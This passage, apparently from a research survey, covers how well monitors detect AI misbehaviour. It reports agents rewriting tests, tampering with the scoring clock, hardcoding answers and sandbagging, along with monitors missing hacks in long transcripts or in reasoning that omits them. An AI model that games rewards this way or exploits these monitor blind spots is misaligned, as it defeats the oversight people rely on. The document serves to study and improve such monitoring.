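| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 94% | 66% | 98% | 99% |
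| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 84% | 55% | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 88% | 73% | 58% | 93% |

The accuracy of GPT-5 Nano, the weakest detector overall, instead rose from 73.6% on the other datasets to 83.0% on MALT and TRACE. Its sensitivity fell by 15.3 points, but its accuracy rose because it wrongly flagged only about 7% of harmless items in MALT and TRACE, compared with about 42% in the other datasets.

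Gemini and the two Llama models had slightly higher specificity on MALT and TRACE than on the other datasets, so a lower threshold there would recover some but not all of the lost sensitivity. The rest would remain lost because these detectors also ranked items less accurately on MALT and TRACE. Gemini's AUROC was 0.902 on those two datasets and 0.978 on the others.

### Behavior and dataset are hard to separate

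Quan and colleagues also report accuracy by type of behavior. Reward tampering means changing the code that computes the reward. Evaluation gaming means passing a check without a real solution, for example by hardcoding the expected answers. Environment exploitation means interfering with parts of the surrounding system, such as its timeout settings. Style gaming here means padding a text to score better on a superficial measure.

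| Detector | Reward tampering | Style gaming | Evaluation gaming | Environment exploitation | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 99% | 95% | 91% | 72% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 95% | 92% | 67% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 91% | 87% | 72% | 91% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 98% | 91% | 79% | 54% | 90% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 58% | 66% | 86% | 79% | 90% |
| Items (at most) | 334 | 2,261 | 1,976 | 43 | 407 |

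These figures are accuracies, not sensitivities, because each category includes harmless items for comparison. Qwen's 72% accuracy on environment exploitation is based on only 43 items, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 57% to 83%.

Each type of misbehavior comes mostly from one dataset, so differences between datasets may explain why environment exploitation seems hard to detect and reward tampering easy. All 334 tampering items come from Countdown-Code, an arithmetic game in which the model can win by rewriting a test file. At least 31 of the 43 environment exploitation items come from TRACE. All 407 deception items come from MALT, and they make up nearly all of the 419 items it supplied.

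The deception column is therefore close to each detector's accuracy on MALT, which is about 91% for Qwen. Without the deception items, the combined result gives an accuracy of about 72% for Qwen, 75% for Gemini and 74% for Maverick, and nearly all the remaining items are from TRACE. Most of the drop on long transcripts therefore seems to come from TRACE, and Qwen's 72% on environment exploitation is no worse than its overall accuracy on TRACE.

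Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) designed TRACE to be difficult. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write coding transcripts in which the hack emerges gradually and takes critical thinking to spot. It also wrote benign transcripts that are near misses and look suspicious until the reader checks them. After three software engineers reviewed the results, 268 transcripts with hacks and 249 benign ones remained, with an average of 26 messages each.

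In the paper's tests, the best model, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hacks and for benign transcripts) of 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it compared several at once. The paper describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but macro F1 does not measure sensitivity, and random guessing on a balanced set would score about 50%. The models also did better when a group contained more benign transcripts. The sensitivity of a monitor that reads transcripts in groups may therefore change as hacks become more or less common, even if the hacks stay the same.

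MALT consists of real agent runs collected by METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models. Its 10,919 transcripts cover 403 tasks and 21 models. METR found 103 runs with unprompted reward hacking, but it got most of its sandbagging examples by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to misbehave. It warns that these examples are often obvious. The best monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false positive rate of 5%, which produces about as many false alarms as METR's staff could review, the best sensitivities were 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging.

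The misbehaving and benign runs in MALT come largely from different models. OpenAI's o3 produced 44 of the roughly 100 reward hacking runs but only one of the 1,014 benign runs that people reviewed. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 produced 988 of those benign runs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced none. Nearly all the reviewed benign runs include visible reasoning, while more than half of the reward hacking runs do not. A detector trained on MALT could therefore score well by detecting which model produced a run or whether its reasoning is missing. The monitors METR tested were not trained on MALT, so they could not have learned these cues from the labels.

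Quan and colleagues recognise that their comparison can't show why detectors do worse on MALT and TRACE, because length, tool use, type of behaviour, how it was elicited and how it was labelled all change together. They also joined the messages without saying who wrote each one, which may contribute, since it probably causes more confusion in a conversation of 26 messages than in a single exchange.

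### The effect of length alone

Researchers can isolate the effect of length by adding irrelevant turns to a transcript. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) did this with synthetic agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns, in which the surrounding turns did not depend on whether the agent had misbehaved. From a single transcript, the monitors could do no better than chance at any length, because the transcript contained no evidence either way. When they received a pair of transcripts and a rule to apply, their average performance declined smoothly with length, but no individual monitor followed this average closely. Two of the seven monitors were nearly perfect on short transcripts and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-transcript results predicted this decline.

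Real transcripts can be far longer than 64 turns. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites a study by Martin and Roger in which leading monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. That is 25 times RH-Detect's token limit, which excluded 153 of the 572 MALT transcripts selected for the benchmark. The benchmark's results therefore don't cover the longest runs, where monitors may do worst.

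### Comparing behaviors with matched pairs

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared behaviors more carefully by pairing each of 1,505 misbehaving responses with a benign response to the same task. It tested 22 monitors, mostly on question answering, code and reasoning rather than on agents. It covered three kinds of misbehavior: safety violations, such as insecure code; sycophancy and bias, where a hint leads the model to a wrong answer; and specification gaming, similar to reward hacking. For four of the monitors, the table gives the share of misbehaving responses caught, followed by the share of benign responses flagged.

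| Monitor | Safety violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% / 29% | 71% / 25% | 82% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99% / 47% | 67% / 21% | 90% / 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% / 40% | 76% / 18% | 79% / 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86% / 52% | 51% / 14% | 62% / 47% |

Three of the four monitors have their lowest sensitivity on sycophancy. But they also raise the fewest false alarms on sycophancy, and Youden's J is highest for that category in three of the four, ranging from 0.37 to 0.58, compared with 0.15 to 0.32 for specification gaming. GPT-4o-mini catches 82% of specification gaming largely because it flags so many responses, including half of the benign ones.

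The benign responses to specification gaming tasks may be unusually easy to mistake for misbehavior. Yang and colleagues elicited gaming by adding temptations to the task, such as a bonus for finishing today, and counted a response as benign if the model did not game the task. A monitor that reacts to the temptation would flag both the gaming response and the benign response paired with it.

Asking monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts mostly changed how readily they flagged. The share of all misbehavior that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught rose from 85% to 93%, but the share of benign responses it flagged rose from 36% to 58%, so J fell from 0.49 to 0.35.

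### What the monitor reads

Quan and colleagues tested how transcript format affects detection. They removed the written reasoning, kept only the reasoning, or had a model copy out the suspicious passages and then judge only those. The figures are AUROCs.

| Input | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen Flash | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.779 | 0.977 | 0.816 |
| Reasoning removed | 0.849 | 0.950 | 0.816 |
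| Reasoning only | 0.655 | 0.645 | 0.588 |
| Suspicious passages only | not tested | 0.958 | 0.788 |

Removing the reasoning helped the small Qwen3.5-4B, harmed Qwen Flash and made no difference to GPT-5 Nano. Both Qwen effects are larger than chance would explain, but their opposite directions could be due partly to the test items. Qwen3.5-4B was tested on 4,988 items from all six datasets, while the other two models were tested on 800 items, none of them from MALT. Running Qwen3.5-4B on the same 800 items would show how much of the difference comes from the items.

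The low scores for reasoning alone are also hard to interpret. For ordinary replies, the researchers counted only text inside special markers as reasoning, so when a reply had no markers, the detector saw only the task. The scores also depend on which passages are copied out. When GPT-5 Nano chose them for Qwen Flash, AUROC fell to 0.879.

METR found that hiding the agent's reasoning made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking. A hack usually leaves traces in the code, whereas deliberate failure can look like ordinary failure unless the agent writes down its intention. Only a few of the reward hacking runs had visible reasoning to hide, so METR could have missed a moderate effect.

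A monitor can miss misbehaviour even when the evidence is visible. In one run, an agent changed the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the true running time. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with timers.

### Training on some datasets and testing on another

Training a detector might close these gaps, but how much it helps depends heavily on the data it is later used on. Quan and colleagues used leave-one-dataset-out testing on Qwen3.5-4B, holding each of six datasets out of training in turn, with three training runs for each.

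| Dataset left out | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jozdien (code and literary tasks) | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| Matonski (computational tasks) | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.895 | +0.036 |

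Training raised the average, but the untrained model would have been a better monitor for behavior like that in School of Reward Hacks, which has short tasks with an openly flawed measure of success. A different training method, which rewarded accurate probabilities, avoided this loss, but its gain of 0.018 was within statistical error and came from a single run.

When the researchers instead split the items at random, the trained detector's AUROC was inflated to 0.997. Fomin found similar inflation in classifiers of malicious prompts. The detector did not transfer to a different format. When trained on multiple-choice questions about reward hacking, it had an AUROC of 0.999 on such questions but 0.492, about chance, on free-form items.

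The small gain on TRACE is weak evidence about training for long transcripts, because the detector could read only 4,096 tokens and the researchers cut the middle out of anything longer. Going by their counts, nearly every TRACE transcript and about three quarters of the MALT ones lost their middle, along with any hack it contained.

Yang and colleagues found that training a model to detect one kind of misbehaviour transferred poorly to another. When they trained Qwen3-8B to detect insecure code, its miss rate on insecure code fell from 14.8% to 0.3%, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 43.3% to 89.9%. Its false positive rate on the same gaming tasks fell from 46.6% to 1.0%, so J (the detection rate minus the false positive rate) barely changed, from 0.10 to 0.09. The model could hardly recognise specification gaming before training either, and had caught more of it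 only because it flagged about half of the samples on these tasks.

### Honest failures as the comparison

In use, many harmless agent runs are honest failures, which can look more like reward hacking than honest successes do. Testing a monitor only against honest successes, the obvious comparison, may therefore overstate its specificity.

Kezendirane built a task in which an agent has to match orders with delivery records. The agent sees a score equal to the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without checking them. It can also fail honestly by recording wrong quantities and then marking everything complete, which produces the same high score. A program labelled each run by replaying the agent's actions, so the labels did not depend on human opinion.

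A small agent, Llama 3.1 8B, produced 14 runs with attempted cheating, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. In 29 of the failures, the score was higher than the agent's real progress, as it is after successful cheating. The AUROC below compares the cheating runs with only those 29 failures. One monitor prompt limited cheating to the two known kinds, and the other defined it by its effect on the score.

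| Monitor and prompt | Cheating caught | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, two known cheats | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, effect on score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, effect on score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.80 |
| Two-rule program | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.98 |

Changing the prompt made the Llama monitor either flag too much or miss too much, while Gemini was better at telling cheating from failure. The 95% interval for Gemini's AUROC is wide (0.66 to 0.93) because there were only 14 cheating runs. The two-rule program did best because its rules describe exactly the kinds of cheating that count as cases.

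Nine successes are too few to compare false alarm rates, so Kezendirane ran a larger study with another small agent. With the prompt about known cheats, the Llama monitor flagged 77 of 162 honest failures and 39 of 113 honest successes. Its specificity was therefore 52% on honest failures and 65% on honest successes, a difference of 13 points (approximate 95% interval 1 to 25). With the other prompt, the difference was 4 points.

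The choice of non-cases thus made a modest difference here, but this was not a hard test. In 160 of the 162 failures, the agent had done some of the work without marking it complete, so its score was lower than its real progress and did not resemble the result of cheating. In the first study, the Llama monitor flagged 15 of the 29 failures with inflated scores and 5 of the 6 without, so an inflated score does not seem to be what triggered the flags.

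False positive rates at other thresholds may also depend on which runs are used for comparison. In the character-training study, the 2% false positive rate is for honest solutions to solvable tasks, and it might be higher for honest attempts at the impossible ones. METR compared reward hacking only with fully benign runs in its main results. When it also included runs with other misbehavior, such as sandbagging, among the negatives, false positives rose because monitors asked to look for one kind of misbehavior often flagged the other.

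In Kezendirane's task, Gemini caught all 10 scripted examples of the two known cheats but none of 25 examples of a third, in which the agent adds extra orders to its list and completes them to raise its score. Gemini usually described the extra work correctly but didn't call it manipulation, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect. The Llama monitor flagged all 25 examples. When it read only the record of actions and results, it flagged none of 25 honest lookalikes. But its explanations were all wrong, typically stating that the agent had removed orders from the list. It may therefore miss versions of the cheat that look slightly different.

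### Hacks that the reasoning does not mention

In many tests of monitors, researchers tell the agent to misbehave or add a hint that invites it to. The agent's reasoning then often mentions the instruction or the hint, which makes the monitor's job easier. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, instead trained three models with rewards that contradicted the stated task, so nothing in the prompt revealed the hack. The tasks were single exchanges, not agent runs:

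- Write a reply within a word limit, with a reward for exceeding it.
- Judge two equally good replies fairly, with a reward for favouring the one from Google's Gemini.
- Write code that passes all the tests, with a reward for passing some but not all.

The trained models hacked in 93% to 100% of replies on the writing and judging tasks and in 59% to 67% on the coding task. A monitor that read the task and the model's reasoning, but not its final answer, flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. Most of its errors were missed hacks. On the writing task, models reasoned mainly about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit.

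Yan and Hewitt summarise performance with a score that combines sensitivity and specificity:

score = adjusted sensitivity × √(specificity on the hacking model × specificity on a correctly trained model)

A correctly trained model sometimes fails the task too, so the adjustment divides sensitivity by the share of hacks that the faulty reward caused and caps the result at 1. A perfect monitor scores 1. Scores were 0.08 to 0.31 on the writing task, 0.01 to 0.04 on the judging task and 0.00 to 0.27 on the coding task. Coding scores varied widely between training runs of the same model, because in some runs the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

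A stronger monitor raised the average score from 0.04 to 0.13, but gave almost no improvement on the judging task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned the preference for Gemini and so contained little evidence to find. These figures apply only to monitors that read the reasoning alone. A monitor that also saw the answers could catch every hack on the writing task by counting words, although partly broken code would still be harder to recognise.

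Changing a model's training can restore the missing evidence to its reasoning. Yan and Hewitt had another model infer from past replies what the reward really favoured, and added that description to half of the training prompts. The trained models learned to state the real goal in their reasoning even without the description, and the monitor's average sensitivity rose from 18% to 85%. On the judging task, the monitor also flagged more reasoning from correctly trained models, because those models now wrote about aiming for a tie regardless of quality.

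## Choosing which outputs humans label

Measuring sensitivity requires outputs whose true status is known. Human labelling is expensive, so evaluators usually label only some of the outputs a monitor has processed. How they choose them can change the measured sensitivity by tens of percentage points, even if every label is correct.

### Three ways to draw a sample

An evaluator can label a random sample of natural traffic, collect unsafe and safe outputs separately, or sample separately from the outputs the monitor flagged and those it didn't. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) explains what the equivalent medical designs can estimate.

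| Sample | Sensitivity and specificity | Precision | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | Yes | Yes | Cases may be very rare |
| Separate cases and non-cases | Yes, for items like those collected | Only if prevalence is known | Collected items may not resemble traffic |
| Separate flagged and unflagged items | Only if the share flagged is known | Yes | Someone must label unflagged items too |

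Labelling a random sample of traffic gives the most trustworthy figures, but most of the labels are wasted on harmless outputs. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, labelling 10,000 outputs yields about ten harmful ones, too few to measure sensitivity well.

Collecting cases separately solves that problem but makes the prevalence artificial. Kohn and colleagues describe a study that compared 63 patients with a spinal abscess to 126 with only spine pain. Five patients with an abscess and one without had all three classic signs, and the researchers reported a precision of 83%. They had set the prevalence at one in three by choosing two controls for each case. At a prevalence of 1%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 9%.

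More seriously, people tend to collect clear examples, such as notorious jailbreaks and ordinary small talk. With few borderline examples, estimates of both sensitivity and specificity are too high. Changing the threshold can't produce this pattern, because it raises one at the expense of the other. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, cite a review of 184 studies in which those that recruited patients and controls separately overestimated diagnostic performance about threefold.

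Using healthy controls doesn't always inflate accuracy estimates. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* pooled eight studies with healthy controls and four whose controls had other diseases. Sensitivity was 89% and specificity 93% with healthy controls, compared with 95% and 96% with diseased controls. The studies tested different AI systems, which may explain why the supposedly harder comparison gave better results.

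Evaluators can also narrow a good sample afterwards by dropping items on which labellers disagree or the monitor gives no clear verdict. The textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* describes two studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. Both used convenience samples and may have left out unclear scans, and their combined sensitivity was 100% and specificity 95%. A third study took consecutive patients and made operators decide even when a scan was unclear, and it found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%.

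When a judge returns an unreadable answer, the cautious rule is to count it as a miss if the item is harmful and as a false alarm if the item is harmless. For a deployed monitor, it makes more sense to score the answer by what the system does in response. For example, if the system blocks the item, the answer counts as a flag.

### Correcting for selective labelling

Partial verification bias arises when humans label a larger share of flagged items than of unflagged ones and the evaluator calculates sensitivity from the labelled items alone. Kohn and colleagues give an extreme example, a study of pain in the lower right abdomen as a sign of appendicitis in children. All 1,366 children in the study had had their appendix removed. Doctors rarely operated on a child without this pain, so the study included few children without it. This made the pain look useless as a sign, with a sensitivity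 of 96% and a specificity of 5%.

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 outputs and flags 500. Humans label all the flagged outputs and a random 475 of the 9,500 unflagged ones.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total labelled | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 470 | 475 | 9,500 |

The labelled items alone suggest a sensitivity of 400/405, or 98.8%, and a specificity of 470/570, or 82.5%. Both are wrong because the labelled set includes every flagged output but only one in twenty of the others. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It has three steps:

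1. Multiply the share of labelled flagged outputs that are harmful by the number flagged. Here, 400/500 × 500 gives 400 cases caught.
2. Multiply the share of labelled unflagged outputs that are harmful by the number unflagged. Here, 5/475 × 9,500 gives about 100 cases missed.
3. Divide the cases caught by all the cases. Here, 400/(400 + 100) gives a sensitivity of 80%.

As a formula, with F outputs flagged, U unflagged, and p and q the harmful shares among the labelled outputs in each group,

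sensitivity = Fp / (Fp + Uq).

The same scaling turns the 470 harmless unflagged outputs into 9,400, so the corrected specificity is 9,400/9,500, or 98.9%. Precision is 80% with or without the correction, because it is calculated only from flagged outputs.

The corrected sensitivity is much less certain than you might expect from 975 labels, because it depends on five harmful outputs that each stand for twenty. The 95% interval for 5 out of 475 is about 0.34% to 2.4%, which means about 32 to 232 missed cases and a sensitivity of roughly 63% to 93%.

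Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show that the correction is unstable when the sample contains few misses. In their example, doctors screen 500 patients and biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans. If five of those 40 have cancer, the corrected sensitivity is 57%. If one does, it is 87%, and if none do, it is 100%. They also found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no false negatives. One false negative would have reduced the figure to 70%.

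A sensitivity estimate of 100% therefore still needs an interval. If none of the 475 unflagged outputs in the worked example had been labeled as harmful, the data would still be compatible with about 73 missed cases and a sensitivity of 84%.

Labelling a larger share of the high-scoring unflagged outputs can reduce the uncertainty. Suppose that 80 of the 100 missed cases are among the 500 unflagged outputs with the highest scores. Labelling 150 of those 500 and 325 of the other 9,000 takes the same number of labels as before, but cuts the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 43 to about 26. The evaluator must then estimate the misses in each group separately and add the two estimates, or equivalently weight each labelled output by one over its chance of selection.

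### What the correction assumes

The correction works only if, among outputs with the same monitor verdict and recorded features, harmful and harmless ones are equally likely to be labelled. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random". Selecting outputs at random guarantees it. If staff label 20% of unflagged long transcripts and 2% of unflagged short ones, the correction still works as long as the evaluator records length and scales up each group separately. The correction fails if staff pick transcripts that look suspicious for reasons nobody recorded.

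A heart study discussed by Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, shows how much a sensitivity estimate can depend on this assumption. Doctors gave 487 patients with chest pain an ultrasound stress test, but only 78 had the more invasive reference test: 50 of the 80 with a positive result and 28 of the 407 with a negative one. The 78 patients alone give a sensitivity of 74%, and the correction lowers it to 24%. The correction assumes that heart disease was as common in the other 379 patients with negative results as in these 28, of whom 15 had it. But doctors may well have chosen the 28 because other signs worried them, in which case the disease would be rarer among the 379 and the corrected figure would be too low. Without any assumption about the patients who did not have the reference test, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 10% to 83%.

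Sensitivity can't be estimated if nobody labels any unflagged outputs. In the worked example, anywhere from none to all of the 9,500 unflagged outputs could then be cases, so sensitivity could be anything from 4% to 100%. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover only flagged replies, so StrongREJECT's sensitivity can't be estimated from them. Labels on flagged outputs alone can still be used to compare two monitors that read the same outputs, provided humans label everything that either one flags. The total number of cases is unknown but the same for both monitors, so if one catches 300 and the other 200, the first is 1.5 times as sensitive.

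Even when several monitors are used to select outputs, humans still need to label some that none of them flagged. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) applied the correction to a study in which 403 men had three screening tests for prostate cancer. Of the men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, and he had it because software had spotted something on his scan. The correction used his result to represent 220 other men. Day and colleagues note the general recommendation to give the reference test to a random share of people who test negative.

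More elaborate statistical methods don't remove this need either. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) compared two new resampling methods with the Begg and Greenes correction, inverse probability weighting and multiple imputation, which fills in the missing labels many times. The new methods gave results comparable to the established ones. All of them assume labels are missing at random, so choosing which outputs to label usually matters more than choosing among these methods.

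### Errors in the labels

The corrections above treat human labels as correct, but labellers make mistakes. If their mistakes are independent of the monitor's, the monitor looks worse than it is, by an amount that depends on how common harmful outputs are. In the invented example below, labellers recognise every harmful output but also label 1% of harmless ones as harmful. In both strata, the monitor catches 90% of truly harmful outputs and flags 1% of harmless ones.

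| | Stratum with 1% harmful | Stratum with 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Truly harmful | 100 | 5,000 |
| Harmless but labelled harmful | 99 | 50 |
| Flagged among those labelled harmful | 91 | about 4,500 |
| Measured sensitivity | 46% | 89% |

The measured sensitivities differ by 43 points, though the true sensitivity is 90% in both strata. Nearly half of the supposed cases in the first stratum are harmless outputs that the monitor correctly didn't flag. An apparent weakness against a rare kind of attack may therefore come from labelling errors, so it's worth rechecking the supposed misses before drawing conclusions. But rechecking only the cases where the label and the monitor disagree introduces bias, because every label that changes will then match the monitor's verdict. A random sample of the cases where they agree needs rechecking too.

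If the labellers and the monitor make the same mistakes, the monitor's measured sensitivity will be too high. Suppose a stratum contains 100 harmful outputs, and 30 of them are so subtle that both the labellers and the monitor miss them. If the monitor catches 60 of the other 70, its measured sensitivity is 86%, but its true sensitivity is 60%. Shared mistakes are most likely in the strata that are hardest for everyone, such as technical subjects the labellers don't understand. Showing labellers the monitor's verdict can also create shared mistakes.

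Another danger is using a stricter check for flagged outputs than for unflagged ones. A company might have experts review every flagged transcript but assume the rest are harmless unless a user complains. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* describes a similar problem with ultrasound for a bowel condition in children. Children with a positive ultrasound had a definitive test, but doctors only observed most of those with a negative one. The reported sensitivity was 93%. If about 10% of the observed children had the condition and recovered on their own, giving every child the definitive test would have produced a sensitivity of 76%.

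### What counts as a successful jailbreak

Even careful labellers will disagree if they are answering different questions. A reply can comply with a harmful request but contain no usable harmful information because its instructions are vague or wrong. In another invented example, a monitor flags 90% of replies that contain usable harmful information and 40% of replies that comply but are useless.

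| | Story attacks | Encoded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that comply | 100 | 100 |
| Replies with usable information | 90 | 30 |
| Usable replies flagged | 81 | 27 |
| Useless replies flagged | 4 | 28 |
| Sensitivity if every compliant reply is a case | 85% | 55% |
| Sensitivity if only usable replies are cases | 90% | 90% |

The 30-point gap between attacks appears under only one of the two definitions. Both definitions are valid. Compliance better measures whether an attack overcame a model's training to refuse, while usable information is closer to the harm that could result. Compliant but useless replies must count as either cases or non-cases, because dropping them would remove many of the hardest items to classify.

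Published evaluations use several definitions. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, compare some common ones:

- Refusal matching counts any reply that doesn't begin with a stock refusal phrase.
- The StrongREJECT rubric considers whether the reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is.
- HarmBench's classifier counts a reply only if it substantively carries out the harmful behavior.

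Davis and colleagues test whether a jailbreak succeeded by showing a language model only the reply and having it infer what request the reply would answer, whereas a judge is usually asked whether the reply answers the original request. A model then writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. In each of five comparisons, a model sees the original request, the reconstructed one and one decoy, and decides whether the reconstruction, the decoy or neither asks for the same thing as the original. The jailbreak counts as successful if the reconstruction is chosen at least three times.

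They tested this method on human-labelled replies from Sorry-Bench, a public benchmark, using three small language models as judges. The table gives the average gap between each method's score and the human label, on a scale from 0 to 1. For refusal matching and for a judge that answers only yes or no, this gap is the share of wrong verdicts.

| Kind of reply | Reconstruction | StrongREJECT rubric | Yes-or-no judge | Refusal matching |
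|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic refusal | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Incoherent reply | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Incomplete answer | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Substantive answer | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.12 |

Refusal matching catches 88% of substantive answers but wrongly counts every incoherent reply as a success. It would therefore exaggerate the success of an attack that often produces gibberish. The yes-or-no judge catches only 38% of substantive answers on average, ranging from 18% to 70% depending on the judge model.

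Reconstruction rarely counts a refusal as a success, but it misses many real successes. In about 40% of the replies that fulfilled the request, the content revealed too little for the model to recover the request. Davis and colleagues accept these misses to avoid false positives, so their method is a reasonable way to obtain a cautious success rate but a poor reference standard for measuring another judge's sensitivity.

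The choice of judge model can matter as much as the definition. For one attack, I-GCG, the reported success rate was 6% with one model as the yes-or-no judge and 88% with another. Each judge model also took part in its own run of the attack, so some of this gap could reflect a real difference in attack success. With reconstruction, the rates ranged from 36% to 48%. These rates are more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since the comparison used no human labels.

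### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

If no single rater is reliable, an evaluator can try to infer the true label from how several raters agree and disagree. Latent class methods, which go back at least to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, treat the true label as an unobserved variable. The basic version assumes that each rater has a fixed sensitivity and specificity, and that raters make mistakes independently given the true label. Three raters can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns, the prevalence and each rater's two error rates, so it can usually be solved.

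A common solution is to alternate between two steps. The algorithm starts with a rough guess about which items are harmful, such as the majority verdict, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

The independence assumption is hard to defend for language models, which often learn from similar data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and 40 of those are in a cipher that none of three judges can read. Each judge independently catches 90% of the other 60 and never raises a false alarm. A latent class model could fit these verdicts perfectly by estimating 60 harmful outputs and a sensitivity of 90%, but each judge's true sensitivity is 54%. More judges that can't read the cipher would make the wrong estimate look more certain. Labelling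 a random sample of the outputs that no judge flagged could reveal the problem.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if judges' errors can depend on one another in any way, their verdicts alone provide no information about the prevalence of harmful items. Any set of verdicts could have come from judges that respond in the same way to harmful and harmless items, and such judges would produce the same verdicts whatever the prevalence. Asking more models or repeating the question doesn't help. Assuming that harmful items receive at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't help either, because the two could still receive equally many.

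Human labels restore some information. If they establish that a judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, and the judge flags a share m of all items, then

(m + b − 1)/b ≤ prevalence ≤ m/a.

If a judge flags 20% of items and has a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 90%, the prevalence must be between 11% and 25%. When there are several judges, Chen and colleagues recommend recording which judge gave each verdict instead of just counting votes. This roughly halved the width of the range in an example with three models labelling toxic text.

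If the human-labelled items are a random sample of the same outputs, evaluators can aim for a single estimate instead of a range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of outputs labelled by both humans and the judge with a much larger set labelled only by the judge.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) directly models the dependence between repeated verdicts from one language model. Its method requires only that the model's false positive and false negative rates sum to less than one, or equivalently that Youden's J is above zero. On one benchmark, the smallest model tested barely met this condition, with a J of 0.09. J also determines how well the method can recover the true labels, so a judge can meet the condition and still be almost useless.

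Ranking models by how often they misbehave is easier than measuring the rates themselves. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove that with unlimited data, a single judge's yes-or-no verdicts identify the true ranking if the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. The share of outputs it flags then rises with the true rate. The result does not extend to scores with three or more levels, where different assumptions about the judge's errors can explain the same scores but imply different rankings.

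It is a strong assumption that the judge has the same error rates for every model, since its sensitivity depends on what each model produces. Ignoring false alarms, if 10% of one model's outputs are harmful and the judge catches 90% of them, it flags 9% of that model's outputs. If 15% of another model's outputs are harmful and the judge catches half of them, it flags 7.5%, so the more harmful model looks safer.

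*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents, whose transcripts can affect a judge's error rates. It advises evaluators to correct a judge's results only where the judge is informative and humans have labelled transcripts of the same kind. Elsewhere, evaluators should report a range of possible values. To check the judge on a new agent, humans should label a random sample of that agent's transcripts, each with a known chance of being selected.

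## Reporting results for each group

A single overall sensitivity doesn't show how sensitivity differs between groups, but when results are split into twenty small groups, chance variation can look like a pattern. A good report gives the counts for each group so that readers can judge how far to trust each figure.

### What the table should contain

Suppose a monitor screens prompts and flags any that score above 0.70. Its evaluators chose that threshold in advance so that the monitor would flag 5% of a separate set of harmless prompts. Each group in the evaluation includes harmless prompts of the same form as its attacks, such as harmless role-play for role-play attacks.

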